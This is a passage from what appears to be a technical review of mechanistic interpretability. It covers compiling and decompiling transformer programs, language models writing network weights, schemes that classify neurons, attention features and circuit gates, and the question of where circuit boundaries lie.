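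### Writing a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues' software works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. *Tracr*, a compiler from Google DeepMind (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), produces a working transformer. It traces which operations depend on which, lists the values each variable can take, and builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation. It then assigns these parts to layers in an order that respects the dependencies, and gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. For a program that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

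Researchers can use compiled models to test their tools, because they know the right answer in advance. But a model that keeps every variable separate has no superposition, which makes it an easy test. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed the residual streams of some compiled models into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix and leaving all other weights fixed. The "x" model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

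A compressed sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model. The difference came from the variable for each token's target position, which the compiled model stored using a separate dimension for each possible position and the compressed model stored as a single number. Training changed this encoding even though it could adjust only one matrix and a penalty discouraged departures from the original layers. Ordinary training has far more freedom, so a correct program for a task is weak evidence about what a trained model does.

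Language models can now write weights too. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) of MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small game-playing networks without training or testing them. Across 1,000 games of a simplified Breakout, its network scored 517.4 points, against 25.3 for a network the team had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its networks scored slightly lower than PPO's in a second game (53.2 against 55.2) and much lower in a third (53.1 against 88.9).

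Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepts these scores but points out how Astra got them. For Breakout, Astra designed a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then turned it into weights. This shows that Astra is a flexible compiler, but not that it understands weights produced by training. Maier also misses an obvious comparison with the same rule written as ordinary code.

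Toumbourou (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Fable 5.2, in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*. Claude had to write code to set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits, with no automatic fitting allowed. It had 50 attempts and saw the network's errors on the training images after each one. In three runs, the final networks recognised 88% to 91% of new digits. They used hand-drawn templates and detectors for lines at different angles, like image-recognition systems from before deep learning. Readers can follow these networks because Claude chose each part for a stated purpose, whereas training produces weights with no explanation of what they do.

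### Recovering code from a trained model

One way to get a readable program out of training is to restrict the model so that it can only learn such programs. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, whose residual stream consists of separate named variables, each holding either a category or a number. A head copies a value from one position or adds up values from all the positions that match a rule, and an MLP works as a lookup table. Early in training, a head may read a mixture of several variables, but training gradually narrows the mixture to one. Software then converts the trained model into Python code.

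*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tests the soft model, the hardened model and the extracted code separately, and shows that information can be lost between them. On the addition of one- and two-digit numbers, a soft model partway through training got 90.50% of the sums completely right, while the code extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. After further training with increasingly sharp choices, accuracy ended at 56.12%. The soft model's accuracy had evidently depended partly on its mixtures.

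Where extraction succeeds, the code makes errors easy to find and explain. One program, which counted how often each value occurs in a list, was correct on all of its sampled test set. Given seven 4s, however, it output "6". The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no "7" among its possible outputs, because no training example required one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model from five random starts. All five models were then correct on all 335,922 inputs the task allows.

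The code for a harder task was much less helpful. A program for ranking values by frequency was given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 and should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. For the second place, most of its calculations together slightly favoured the right answer, scoring "3" at 15.894 and "4" at 15.797. Another calculation correctly counted four 4s, but its learned weights took 8.584 off the score for "3" and only 1.445 off the score for "4", so "4" won. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned heads and MLPs, and Lee and colleagues could explain this error but not the whole algorithm. So a computation can be fully written out in Python and still be about as hard to understand as a circuit.

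Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from small GPT-2-style models with ordinary architecture and training. They translate each model into their own dialect, D-RASP, which uses softmax attention where the original RASP has yes-or-no selection. Normalisation gets in the way because it divides by a number that depends on the activations. They therefore assume that a constant can replace this number:

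(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β  →  (x − mean) × γ′ + β

If the replacement is exact, they can prove that some D-RASP program does precisely what the model does.

The proof gives every path through the model its own variable. The model starts with two variables, the token and its position. A first-layer head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens and positions with positions, so its `select` step has four parts. Its output becomes two new variables, one for the tokens it gathered and one for their positions. If the first layer has four heads and an MLP, the heads add eight variables and the MLP adds one, for a total of 11. Every head in the next layer can compare each of these with all the others. For finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer model translates into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model into one of 16,201,616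 lines.

Almost all of these lines are unnecessary. The team's software removes operations as long as the output hardly changes, and replaces learned matrices with simple conditions such as "key equals query" where it can. Both models for the most-frequent-character task reduce to the same three lines. The first averages the tokens seen so far, which gives each character's share of the text. The second uses these shares directly as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

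Some recovered programs involve more steps. To copy a text that has no repeated tokens, one model runs the two steps of an induction head. To check brackets nested up to four deep, another model computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Its MLP allows another opening bracket while the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. The marker occurs once, so this means fewer than four brackets are open. The MLP allows the text to end when the two bracket shares are equal.

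Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's predictions match the model's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 11 algorithmic tasks, 8 had a model that still worked on the longer inputs, and the method succeeded for all 8 and failed for the other 3. Of 17 formal languages (sets of strings with exact rules, such as balanced brackets), 14 had a model that generalised to longer strings. Decompilation succeeded for 9 of those 14 and for none of the other 3.

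The results fit the conjecture about short programs well, although a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a model has no short program. For brackets nested up to three deep, for example, the model worked on longer strings but failed with the simplified normalisation. The 90% threshold also means that a program's output can differ from its model's on up to one input in ten. Different random starts and pruning settings can produce different programs, though the team says these are often similar in practice.

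A D-RASP program covers many more inputs than a circuit found on one prompt. In the copying task, the token to copy might be anywhere in the text. A circuit that lists connections between positions needs a separate connection for each place the token could be, and a longer text needs a new circuit. In the program, a single `select` line covers every position and length. An attribution graph lacks this generality, but so far the method has produced such programs only for models with one to four layers, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

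### Programs for parts of a language model

Another approach is to describe a language model one component at a time. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran four models on simple children's stories and recorded where each attention head attended. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the strongest 2.5% of a head's attention weights and asked it for a Python function that would predict the head's attention pattern from the text. Claude could revise the function once after seeing where the function did best and worst. The four models have 1,664 heads in total, and the full set of functions cost about $150.

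They scored each function by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's real one. For every pair of tokens, they took the smaller and the larger of the two weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the function puts all its attention on the first, the overlap is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 67%. With the best function from the library for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

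For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a function written for another head fit better than the one written for it. Many of the functions therefore seem to capture common attention patterns more than the specific role of one head. In GPT-2, a substantial fraction of heads matched functions that mainly attend to the first token, which is often how a head stays inactive.

High overlap doesn't guarantee that a function can replace a head, so Hayes and colleagues substituted functions for heads in the models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16% on average. Deleting the same heads instead provides a baseline for judging the functions. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama, deletion always raised perplexity more than the functions did. In TinyLlama, the two raised perplexity equally until about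 a quarter of the heads were gone, probably because those heads contributed little. On question-answering tests, functions and deletion gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 until about half of the heads had been replaced.

These functions also reveal little about composition. They determine only where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what it copies and writes. Their input is the text itself, whereas a real head reads what earlier layers have written. For example, a Python function for an induction head can search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token. It could predict the head's attention perfectly without modeling the earlier head that makes the search possible. Writing out a chain would require each function to take the outputs of earlier functions as its inputs.

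The MIT post on weight-space programming suggests that language models might read programs from raw weights. Astra identified the copying heads in three small character-level language models with no false positives, though Maier notes that it used Elhage and colleagues' published method for finding such heads. Astra also named the game that each of four small networks had been trained to play. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled person could identify the games too. The networks' inputs correspond directly to squares of the playing field and have labels such as "agent", so a heatmap of the first layer's weights practically shows the game.

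The post's best-known experiment changes a model's program without recovering it. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small reasoning model that often gets stuck repeating itself. The team asked Astra to make it better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

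Astra had found a direction v that the model writes into the residual stream when it is looping, and changed the output matrices of two MLPs to counteract it. If W is such a matrix and h is the list of neuron activations, an edit of this kind can be written as

(W − v uᵀ) h = W h − (u · h) v

where u determines how strongly to push against v. The edited MLP writes what it wrote before, minus some multiple of the looping direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) of UC San Diego therefore class the edit as steering, in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They got better results by training the vector that determines the strength. Barry (2026) shows in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that a standard optimisation method can choose the changes in a couple of minutes and alter an eighth as many weights. Astra took about eight hours.

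Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT post's summary conflates different techniques. Astra read raw weights to name the games, but used Python to repair Qwen. The repair is real, and it shows that one can fix a fault after finding a single harmful variable, without explaining how Qwen solves mathematics problems. When the team tried the same on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Gemma's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

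### When two programs count as the same

On short texts with three letters, the one-layer table and the two-layer double count give the same answers but take different steps. Comparing their code wouldn't show whether a difference matters, since renaming a variable also changes the code. Researchers need a criterion for which differences matter to tell whether two models work the same way, or whether two decompilations of one model agree.

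*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing programs by the models that could run them. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these models, so Sun and Toneva generate samples by altering components of a model that play no part in the task. They treat each altered model as another implementation of the same program.

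Their test then asks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered version than to those of the second model. The distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other, in both directions. If the two models run the same program, the answer should be "yes" about half the time. After 2n comparisons with s answers of "yes", the score is

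1 − |s/n − 1|

If half the answers are "yes", s = n and the score is 1. If each model is always closer to its own altered version, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models with known programs. They used RASP to build six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 versions of each. Four of the six sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two different programs are related.

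Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like Mahale's about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that the two families complete these sentences with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The test indicates that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters run the same program. If so, researchers could study the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

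The test can be run without knowing what the program is. But it requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and Mahale found that the answer can depend heavily on the settings of the circuit-finding software. The test may also distinguish between models that store the same variable in different ways. The compiled sorting model in *Tracr* used one dimension per target position, while its compressed version used a single number. A linear map can turn the separate dimensions into the number, but not the reverse. Someone who cares about the algorithm would probably call these the same program, while someone who wants to edit the variable has good reason to treat them as different.

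### How well the word "program" fits

The comparison to a program works best for variables, since many neuron outputs keep their meaning from layer to layer. Steps also have a fixed order wherever one uses another's output. Steps that don't depend on each other can run in the same layer, so a transformer is closer to a spreadsheet, where each cell depends only on its inputs, than to a list of instructions that run one at a time.

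Reuse is more limited. All positions in the text run through the same layers, so an operation learned once is available at every position. But a standard transformer runs each layer only once per pass, so if a chain needs the same lookup twice in a row at one position, the model generally needs two copies of it at different depths. Wu and colleagues' variable-assignment model, for example, mostly used different heads for different hops.

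Graded values cause more trouble. The original RASP either selects a pair of positions or doesn't, whereas a trained head may spread its attention unevenly over many positions. D-RASP can express this uneven attention exactly, but the line of code then contains a table of learned numbers unless a simple rule can replace the table. For brackets nested up to 2 or up to 12 deep, Huang and colleagues found models that gave opening and closing brackets different attention weights. Later steps had to compensate, which made the programs more complicated than the one for a depth of 4.

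Parallel routes are easy to write down but hard to read. One could complete the program for capitals by adding the scores from the Texas route and the direct route:

```
score = via_state(city) + memorised(city)
```

A sum of two terms is still easy to understand. But the frequency-ranking program adds up the contributions of many variables, and no single line explains its answer. Addition in Claude, which uses parallel heuristics, is similar. A program of this form can be exact without giving the short explanation that a person might expect from a program.

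A standard transformer differs most from ordinary code in that it can't repeat a step until some condition is met. RASP has no such loops either, because the number of layers is fixed before the model receives the input. In an addition program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand, carrying digits one column at a time took n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers.

A language model can loop by writing text, since each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. The copying program outputs one token per pass, so it needs a hundred passes to copy a hundred tokens. Some newer designs also run the same layers several times within a pass, which is a kind of loop. Latent Space, a newsletter with early access to GPT-6 Astra, calls the model "lightly looped", though outsiders' information about its architecture is mostly rumour.

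## What types of program and program step have been distinguished?

Researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy of the programs inside language models, and the existing schemes classify different things. One classifies single neurons by their weights, another classifies the rules that activate a feature in an attention head's output, and a third classifies the connections between components by their logic. Elhage and colleagues classify the composition between pairs of heads into three kinds, according to whether it occurs through a head's query, key or value. Researchers also describe whole algorithms with words like "lookup" and "heuristic", which have no fixed definitions.

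### Neurons sorted by what they read and write

A gated neuron has two read vectors, w_gate and w_in, and one write vector, w_out. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by how well the write vector lines up with each read vector. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 counts as lined up, and anything in between counts as roughly perpendicular. For the gate, the sign of the cosine doesn't matter, because flipping w_in and w_out together reverses it without changing what the neuron does. With three possibilities for w_in and two for w_gate, there are six classes:

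| Class | w_out compared with w_in | w_out compared with w_gate | Effect on the residual stream when the gate reading is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Lined up | Adds more of the direction the neuron detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Lined up | Removes some of that direction |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Perpendicular | Strengthens what w_in reads, if the gate's condition holds |
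| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Perpendicular | Weakens what w_in reads, if the gate's condition holds |
| Proportional change | Perpendicular | Lined up | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, by an amount that depends on w_in |
| Orthogonal output | Perpendicular | Perpendicular | Writes a direction that the neuron didn't read |

The "review" and "again" neurons in OLMo-7B are examples of enrichment and depletion. A conditional enrichment neuron in the same model strengthens "well", for example after "Oh". A conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the stream suggests "today" or "nowadays" and "these" is missing, which makes sense before "these days". The proportional change neuron promotes "when" if it is absent from the stream but words about time are present, and suppresses it further if both are absent. An orthogonal output neuron detects that an expression of place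 such as "here" or "therein" is likely and promotes "there". Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and all are in the last few layers, so a typical neuron may be much harder to describe.

The scheme classifies every neuron, whereas an earlier one based on what neurons promote or suppress covered only 1–5% of them. But most neurons fall into the least informative class, orthogonal output, which contains 75% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. More than 80% of the rest are conditional enrichment neurons, so the other four classes together contain less than 5% of all neurons.

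The 75% figure depends heavily on the threshold. Gerstner and Schütze found no separate cluster of neurons with both cosines near zero, and many of the neurons they call orthogonal belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion. The residual stream in this model has 3,072 dimensions, where two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 therefore reflects a real relationship between what a neuron reads and what it writes, although it is classified as no relationship under their scheme.

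A neuron's input and output directions can also line up when they represent different concepts, because related concepts can have similar directions. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could therefore fall into the same class as one that reads "Ireland" and writes more of "Ireland". In a program, the first neuron looks up a capital, while the second only increases an existing variable.

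The word "conditional" can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron's w_gate is (1, 0), its w_in is (0, 1), and the direction for some concept is (1, 1). The two read vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction, so the neuron checks for the same concept twice. Gerstner and Schütze found this double checking in many neurons. The neuron's activation is positive in only a quarter of the plane, whereas it would be positive in half if the two read vectors were identical. A program would need only one condition to represent this neuron, though its class might suggest two.

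### Rules for attention features

Neuron classes don't cover attention. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on each attention head's output and describe what activates the resulting features. They distinguish three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one thing occurs earlier in the text and another occurs at the current position. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could activate a feature for "English".
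- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a particular thing is present. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" might suppress "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than something else.

All three follow from two numbers that one can calculate from the weights. If q is a feature at the current position, k is a feature at an earlier one, and u is the direction that the output feature responds to, then

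attention score = q · W_QK k

value score = u · W_V k

The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k, and the value score measures how much attending to k activates the output feature. The pair forms a skip-gram rule if both scores are high, and an absence rule if the attention score is high but the value score is negative. Counting rules can arise when several pairs compete for the head's attention.

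In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one feature is active on "then" after an earlier "If", and this pair of tokens explains most of its behaviour. Another feature is active on the "com" at the end of a web address. The token "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079 with "com". The token "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score of −0.007, so the feature is suppressed in Twitter addresses.

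The negative value score accounts for very little of this effect. Suppose "com" puts half its attention on "://", which contributes 0.5 × 0.119, or about 0.060. If half the attention then goes to "twitter" and only a fifth to "://", the contribution from "://" falls to 0.024, while "twitter" subtracts only 0.0035. Roughly nine tenths of the total drop comes from the reduced attention to "://".

The input features come from a dictionary of 24,576, so each output feature has about 600 million possible key-query pairs. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores, find the 100 queries that attend most to each, and rank the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their measured effect on a small set of texts. They then use the best pairs to predict whether the output feature is active. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features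 well. Features in higher layers needed more rules and were still harder to predict.

To find absence rules, the team looked for a "distractor", an earlier feature that attracts more attention than the best key and has a negative value score. The paper reports distractors for over a fourth of first-layer features in its abstract, over a third in its introduction, and a majority of skip-gram features in its results section. Distractors found in the weights may also seldom matter in practice, since they were present in only 5–25% of the texts that contained the skip-gram pattern. But when the team added the distracting word to the start of first-layer examples, the feature's average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy.

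The prediction test hardly penalises a description that omits absence rules, because its inactive examples are random texts and very few of those contain a Twitter address. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours rules that are too broad. Reading only a feature's strongest examples also hides absence rules, because those examples don't include the cases where something suppresses the feature.

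Counting rules have the least evidence. The team found a few examples, including a first-layer feature that tends to become more active as "games" recurs, but did not estimate how common such rules are.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported circuits in image-recognition models that computed AND, OR or XOR over visual features. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the connections in language model circuits, where a "receiver" component reads a signal supplied by "sender" components. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes separately.

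Their toy model has two attention heads as senders. Each writes 1, except that the second writes 1.5 in the ADDER version. The receiver applies a function to the sum x:

| Gate | Function | Both heads on | First head off | Second head off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Patching in both directions distinguishes the gates. "Noising" copies one signal at a time into the normal run from a corrupted prompt, such as the Mary and John sentence with the second "John" changed to "Alice", and "denoising" does the reverse. In the table, noising moves from "both on" to one of the middle columns, which changes the output for AND and ADDER but not for OR. Denoising moves from "both off" to a middle column, which changes the output for OR and ADDER but not for AND. Heimersheim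 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, had already worked through the AND and OR cases. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

Most circuit-finding methods use noising alone, so they miss one or both sides of an OR gate. A gradient method misses both because it estimates the effect of each connection with all the others intact. A greedy search removes connections one by one. It deletes whichever side of the gate it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other. Methods that learn which connections to keep also tend to keep only one side, and which one depends on their random starting values.

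Missing OR gates makes the circuits unstable. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits with 30 random seeds. For the Mary and John task, they compared circuits of 5,000 connections found by a method that learns which connections to keep. Two circuits found by noising alone differed, on average, in about 510 more connections than two found by combining noising and denoising. Missed OR gates may therefore explain some of the instability that Mahale found on the same task, though Mahale also varied many other settings.

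A circuit that includes only one side of an OR gate still reproduces the model's output. Chen and colleagues concede that their more complete circuits, which include both sides, don't reproduce it more faithfully, and that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical. But when a circuit is deleted from the model, performance on the task drops more if the circuit includes both sides, because neither is left as a backup.

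The gates in GPT-2 small were often consistent with earlier findings about its heads. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that reads the previous token. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, and usually connected nearby layers. ADDER gates combined early and late signals and had the largest effect on the output.

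The proportions of each type found depend on the search method, so they can't be read as facts about GPT-2. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. The other two methods found far fewer OR connections, and the one that learns which connections to keep also found few AND connections. That method scores each connection separately, so if an AND gate with two senders has an effect of 0.8, each sender is credited with only 0.4 and is more likely to be dropped.

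Real components also may not fit any of the three patterns exactly. Suppose the receiver computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and each head writes 1. With both heads on, the output is 1.5. Switching one off lowers it by 1, to 0.5, while restoring one from zero raises it by only 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, only the noising search would find the connection, so it would be labelled AND. With a cutoff of 0.4, both searches would find it, so it would be labelled ADDER. Chen and colleagues try to limit such errors by making both searches return the same number of connections.

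The scheme also has no gate for suppression. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of their three gates, but this can't be true if senders only promote the receiver. In XOR, for example, turning on a second input turns the output off. The web address feature also needs suppression, since its rule amounts to "'://' and 'com' and no 'twitter'". An ADDER gate with negative contributions could handle both cases, but "ADDER" would then cover two very different kinds of step.

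### Lookup, heuristics, procedures and planning

Descriptions of whole algorithms usually involve four ideas. A lookup stores an answer for each input. Heuristics are narrow rules, each of which gets some inputs right or supplies part of the answer. A general procedure applies the same steps to every input in its range. Planning chooses something that will come later and uses it to decide what comes first. Different tests separate them:

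| Contrast | Behavioural test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup or heuristics | Use new inputs. A lookup fails on them, while heuristics get some right. | Switch off one unit. A lookup loses one answer, while heuristics lose part of many answers. |
| Lookup or procedure | Use inputs longer or larger than any in training. Only the procedure should still work. | Change an intermediate value. A lookup has none, while a procedure gives the answer that follows from the new value. |
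| Heuristics or procedure | Use inputs on which the known shortcuts give the wrong answer. | Change a value on one route. Under a procedure the whole answer follows, while under heuristics the other routes still pull towards the old one. |
| Planning or any of the others | Check whether earlier words suit a later one. This is only suggestive. | Change the planned word in advance and check whether the words before it change to suit it. |

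Claude's addition behaves like a set of heuristics on the causal test, because suppressing one lookup feature made the last digit wrong but left the answer's approximate size intact. Wu and colleagues' variable chains pass the third behavioural test for a procedure whenever the number starts below the second line. Most of the Qwen-3 rhymes failed the last causal test, which is the condition for backward planning.

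The behavioural tests have gaps. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, so a model may have seen all of them in training, leaving no new inputs to try. Failure on a larger input doesn't prove that a model uses a lookup, either. Lee and colleagues' counting program failed on seven 4s only because it had no "7" to output. The causal tests require a researcher to know which value to change. A failed swap could mean that the model has no intermediate value or that the researcher changed the wrong part of the residual stream.

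The four types overlap. The procedure for capitals consists of two lookups. Claude's heuristics for addition also include lookups, such as the feature for a 6 and a 9. Wu and colleagues' model contains both a procedure and a shortcut. Planning can be combined with any of the other three. For example, a model could look up a rhyming word and then plan a line around it. It therefore makes more sense to assign a type to a particular step, or to a particular range of inputs, than to a whole model.

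No one has reliably estimated how much of a language model's behaviour belongs to each type, and even very small models are hard to classify with confidence. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on an algorithmic task. The largest one that Hilton's team at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The team put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it. For a model with billions of parameters, calling something a "procedure" can only mean that it passed certain tests on certain inputs.

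### Whether the types hold up

The neuron classes don't overlap, and neither do the gate types, because a threshold or a comparison of two searches puts each case into exactly one class. The attention rules can overlap. For example, the web address feature follows both a skip-gram rule and an absence rule.

A scheme that classifies everything will also classify noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives.

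With random weights, nearly every neuron would be an orthogonal output neuron, so the 25% in other classes must result from training. Chen and colleagues report no random-weight baseline for gates, but they did check their labels by deleting either one or two connections to the same receiver. For AND gates, deleting one did about as much damage as deleting two. For OR gates, deleting one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, deleting two did much more damage than deleting one. This supports the distinction on the Mary and John task, but comparing with an untrained model would still show how many gates the method finds when none have been learned.

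Two people who run the same software with the same settings will get the same neuron classes, but they may get different classes if they start from different units. Transcoder features have only one read vector, so they can't be conditional in this sense. As Shabalin and Piotrowski note, a strongly active gated neuron acts roughly like a detector for a single direction that combines its two read vectors. If these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a perfect conditional enrichment neuron would correspond to a feature whose read and write vectors have a cosine of 0.71, which is plain enrichment. If the neuron's cosine between w_in and w_out were 0.6, the feature's would be only 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the feature would count as orthogonal.

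A proportional change neuron would split into an enrichment feature for positive activations, where it adds the direction that the gate detects, and a depletion feature for negative activations, where it subtracts that direction. The same computation can therefore fall into different classes depending on whether it is described in neurons or features. The modes that Tigges and colleagues find also differ from these classes, because they depend on what a neuron does in a circuit, and one neuron can have several modes.

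Disagreements about whole algorithms can be more serious, such as whether the hand-built XOR model follows a two-step procedure or uses a lookup table. An intervention between the layers settled that question, but no intervention can settle disagreements about definitions, such as what counts as planning a rhyme.

### Where one program ends and the next begins

All these schemes assume that someone has already decided what to classify. For a neuron this is easy. For a circuit it is hard even when every connection is known, as another toy example from Chen and colleagues shows:

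B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

C = B₁ + B₂

The smallest circuit that reproduces C needs only one side of the OR gate, so it can leave out either A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys C must include both sides of the OR gate, but it can leave out either A₁ or A₂, because breaking one side of the AND gate is enough. Each criterion therefore allows two circuits, and each circuit has five of the diagram's six connections, so none of the four is the whole computation.

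Another problem is that shared parts make programs hard to count. Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in explicit sums, journal citations and astronomical tables. One could call this one addition program with three uses, or three programs that share a step. The attribution graphs don't show which description is right, because each graph covers only one prompt.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November 2026 essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, treats this as the central difficulty. The author began with a Darwinian picture in which circuits are units of selection that compete during training, and saw the exact boundaries between circuits as a detail to formalise later. The author now thinks that such details are the real source of confusion. The predictions of the Darwinian picture vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and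 the obvious definitions don't seem consistent with each other. The essay concludes that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation, meaning a clearer account of what kinds of things a network contains.

Its own proposal, which it calls incomplete, starts from the idea that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together". One would look for parts that training selects together and call those a circuit, rather than define a circuit first and then ask how training affects it.

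Wu and colleagues' variable-assignment model shows how a definition based on training history could differ from one based on function. Its first-line guess appeared earlier in training than its step-by-step route, so a definition based on training history would probably treat them as two circuits. In the finished model, though, they work as one system, and predicting the model's answers requires accounting for both. There is still good reason to keep them apart when studying what would have happened if training had stopped earlier or used different examples.

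## In which layers do the different types occur, and how is that measured?

A whole program spans several layers because its steps run at different depths. Researchers can count the neurons of each input-output class in every layer without running the model, because a neuron's weights alone determine its class. Locating learned features, subtasks or stages of processing requires less direct methods, whose results don't always agree.

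### Counting one type of neuron

OLMo-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each. Gerstner and Schütze found many conditional depletion neurons in it, which weaken what they read if a condition holds. One can locate this type in six steps:

1. Choose the unit, here a single MLP neuron.
2. State the rule for the type before counting. A neuron is conditional depletion if the cosine between w_in and w_out is below −0.5 and the cosine between w_gate and w_out is between −0.5 and 0.5.
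3. Count the neurons that meet the rule in each layer. The peak is in layer 9, with 1,418.
4. Divide by the number of neurons in the layer: 1,418 / 8,192 = 17%.
5. Compare the result with a control. With random weights, nearly every neuron would be an orthogonal output neuron, so 17% is far above chance.
6. Repeat the count in other models and compare layers at the same relative depth. The numbering starts at zero, so layer 9 is the tenth of 16, a little past the middle.

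Step 4 doesn't change how OLMo-1B's layers rank, because they all have the same number of neurons. It matters when comparing models of different widths, and even more for learned features, whose number the researcher chooses.

Random weights are a weak control because training could push most of a layer's read and write vectors towards a few common directions. Many pairs would then line up even if the individual neurons had no such function. Shuffling the write vectors among the layer's neurons would show how often this happens. The count also doesn't measure how much a class is used, since one that makes up a sixth of a layer could rarely be active.

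### Enrichment in early layers, depletion in late ones

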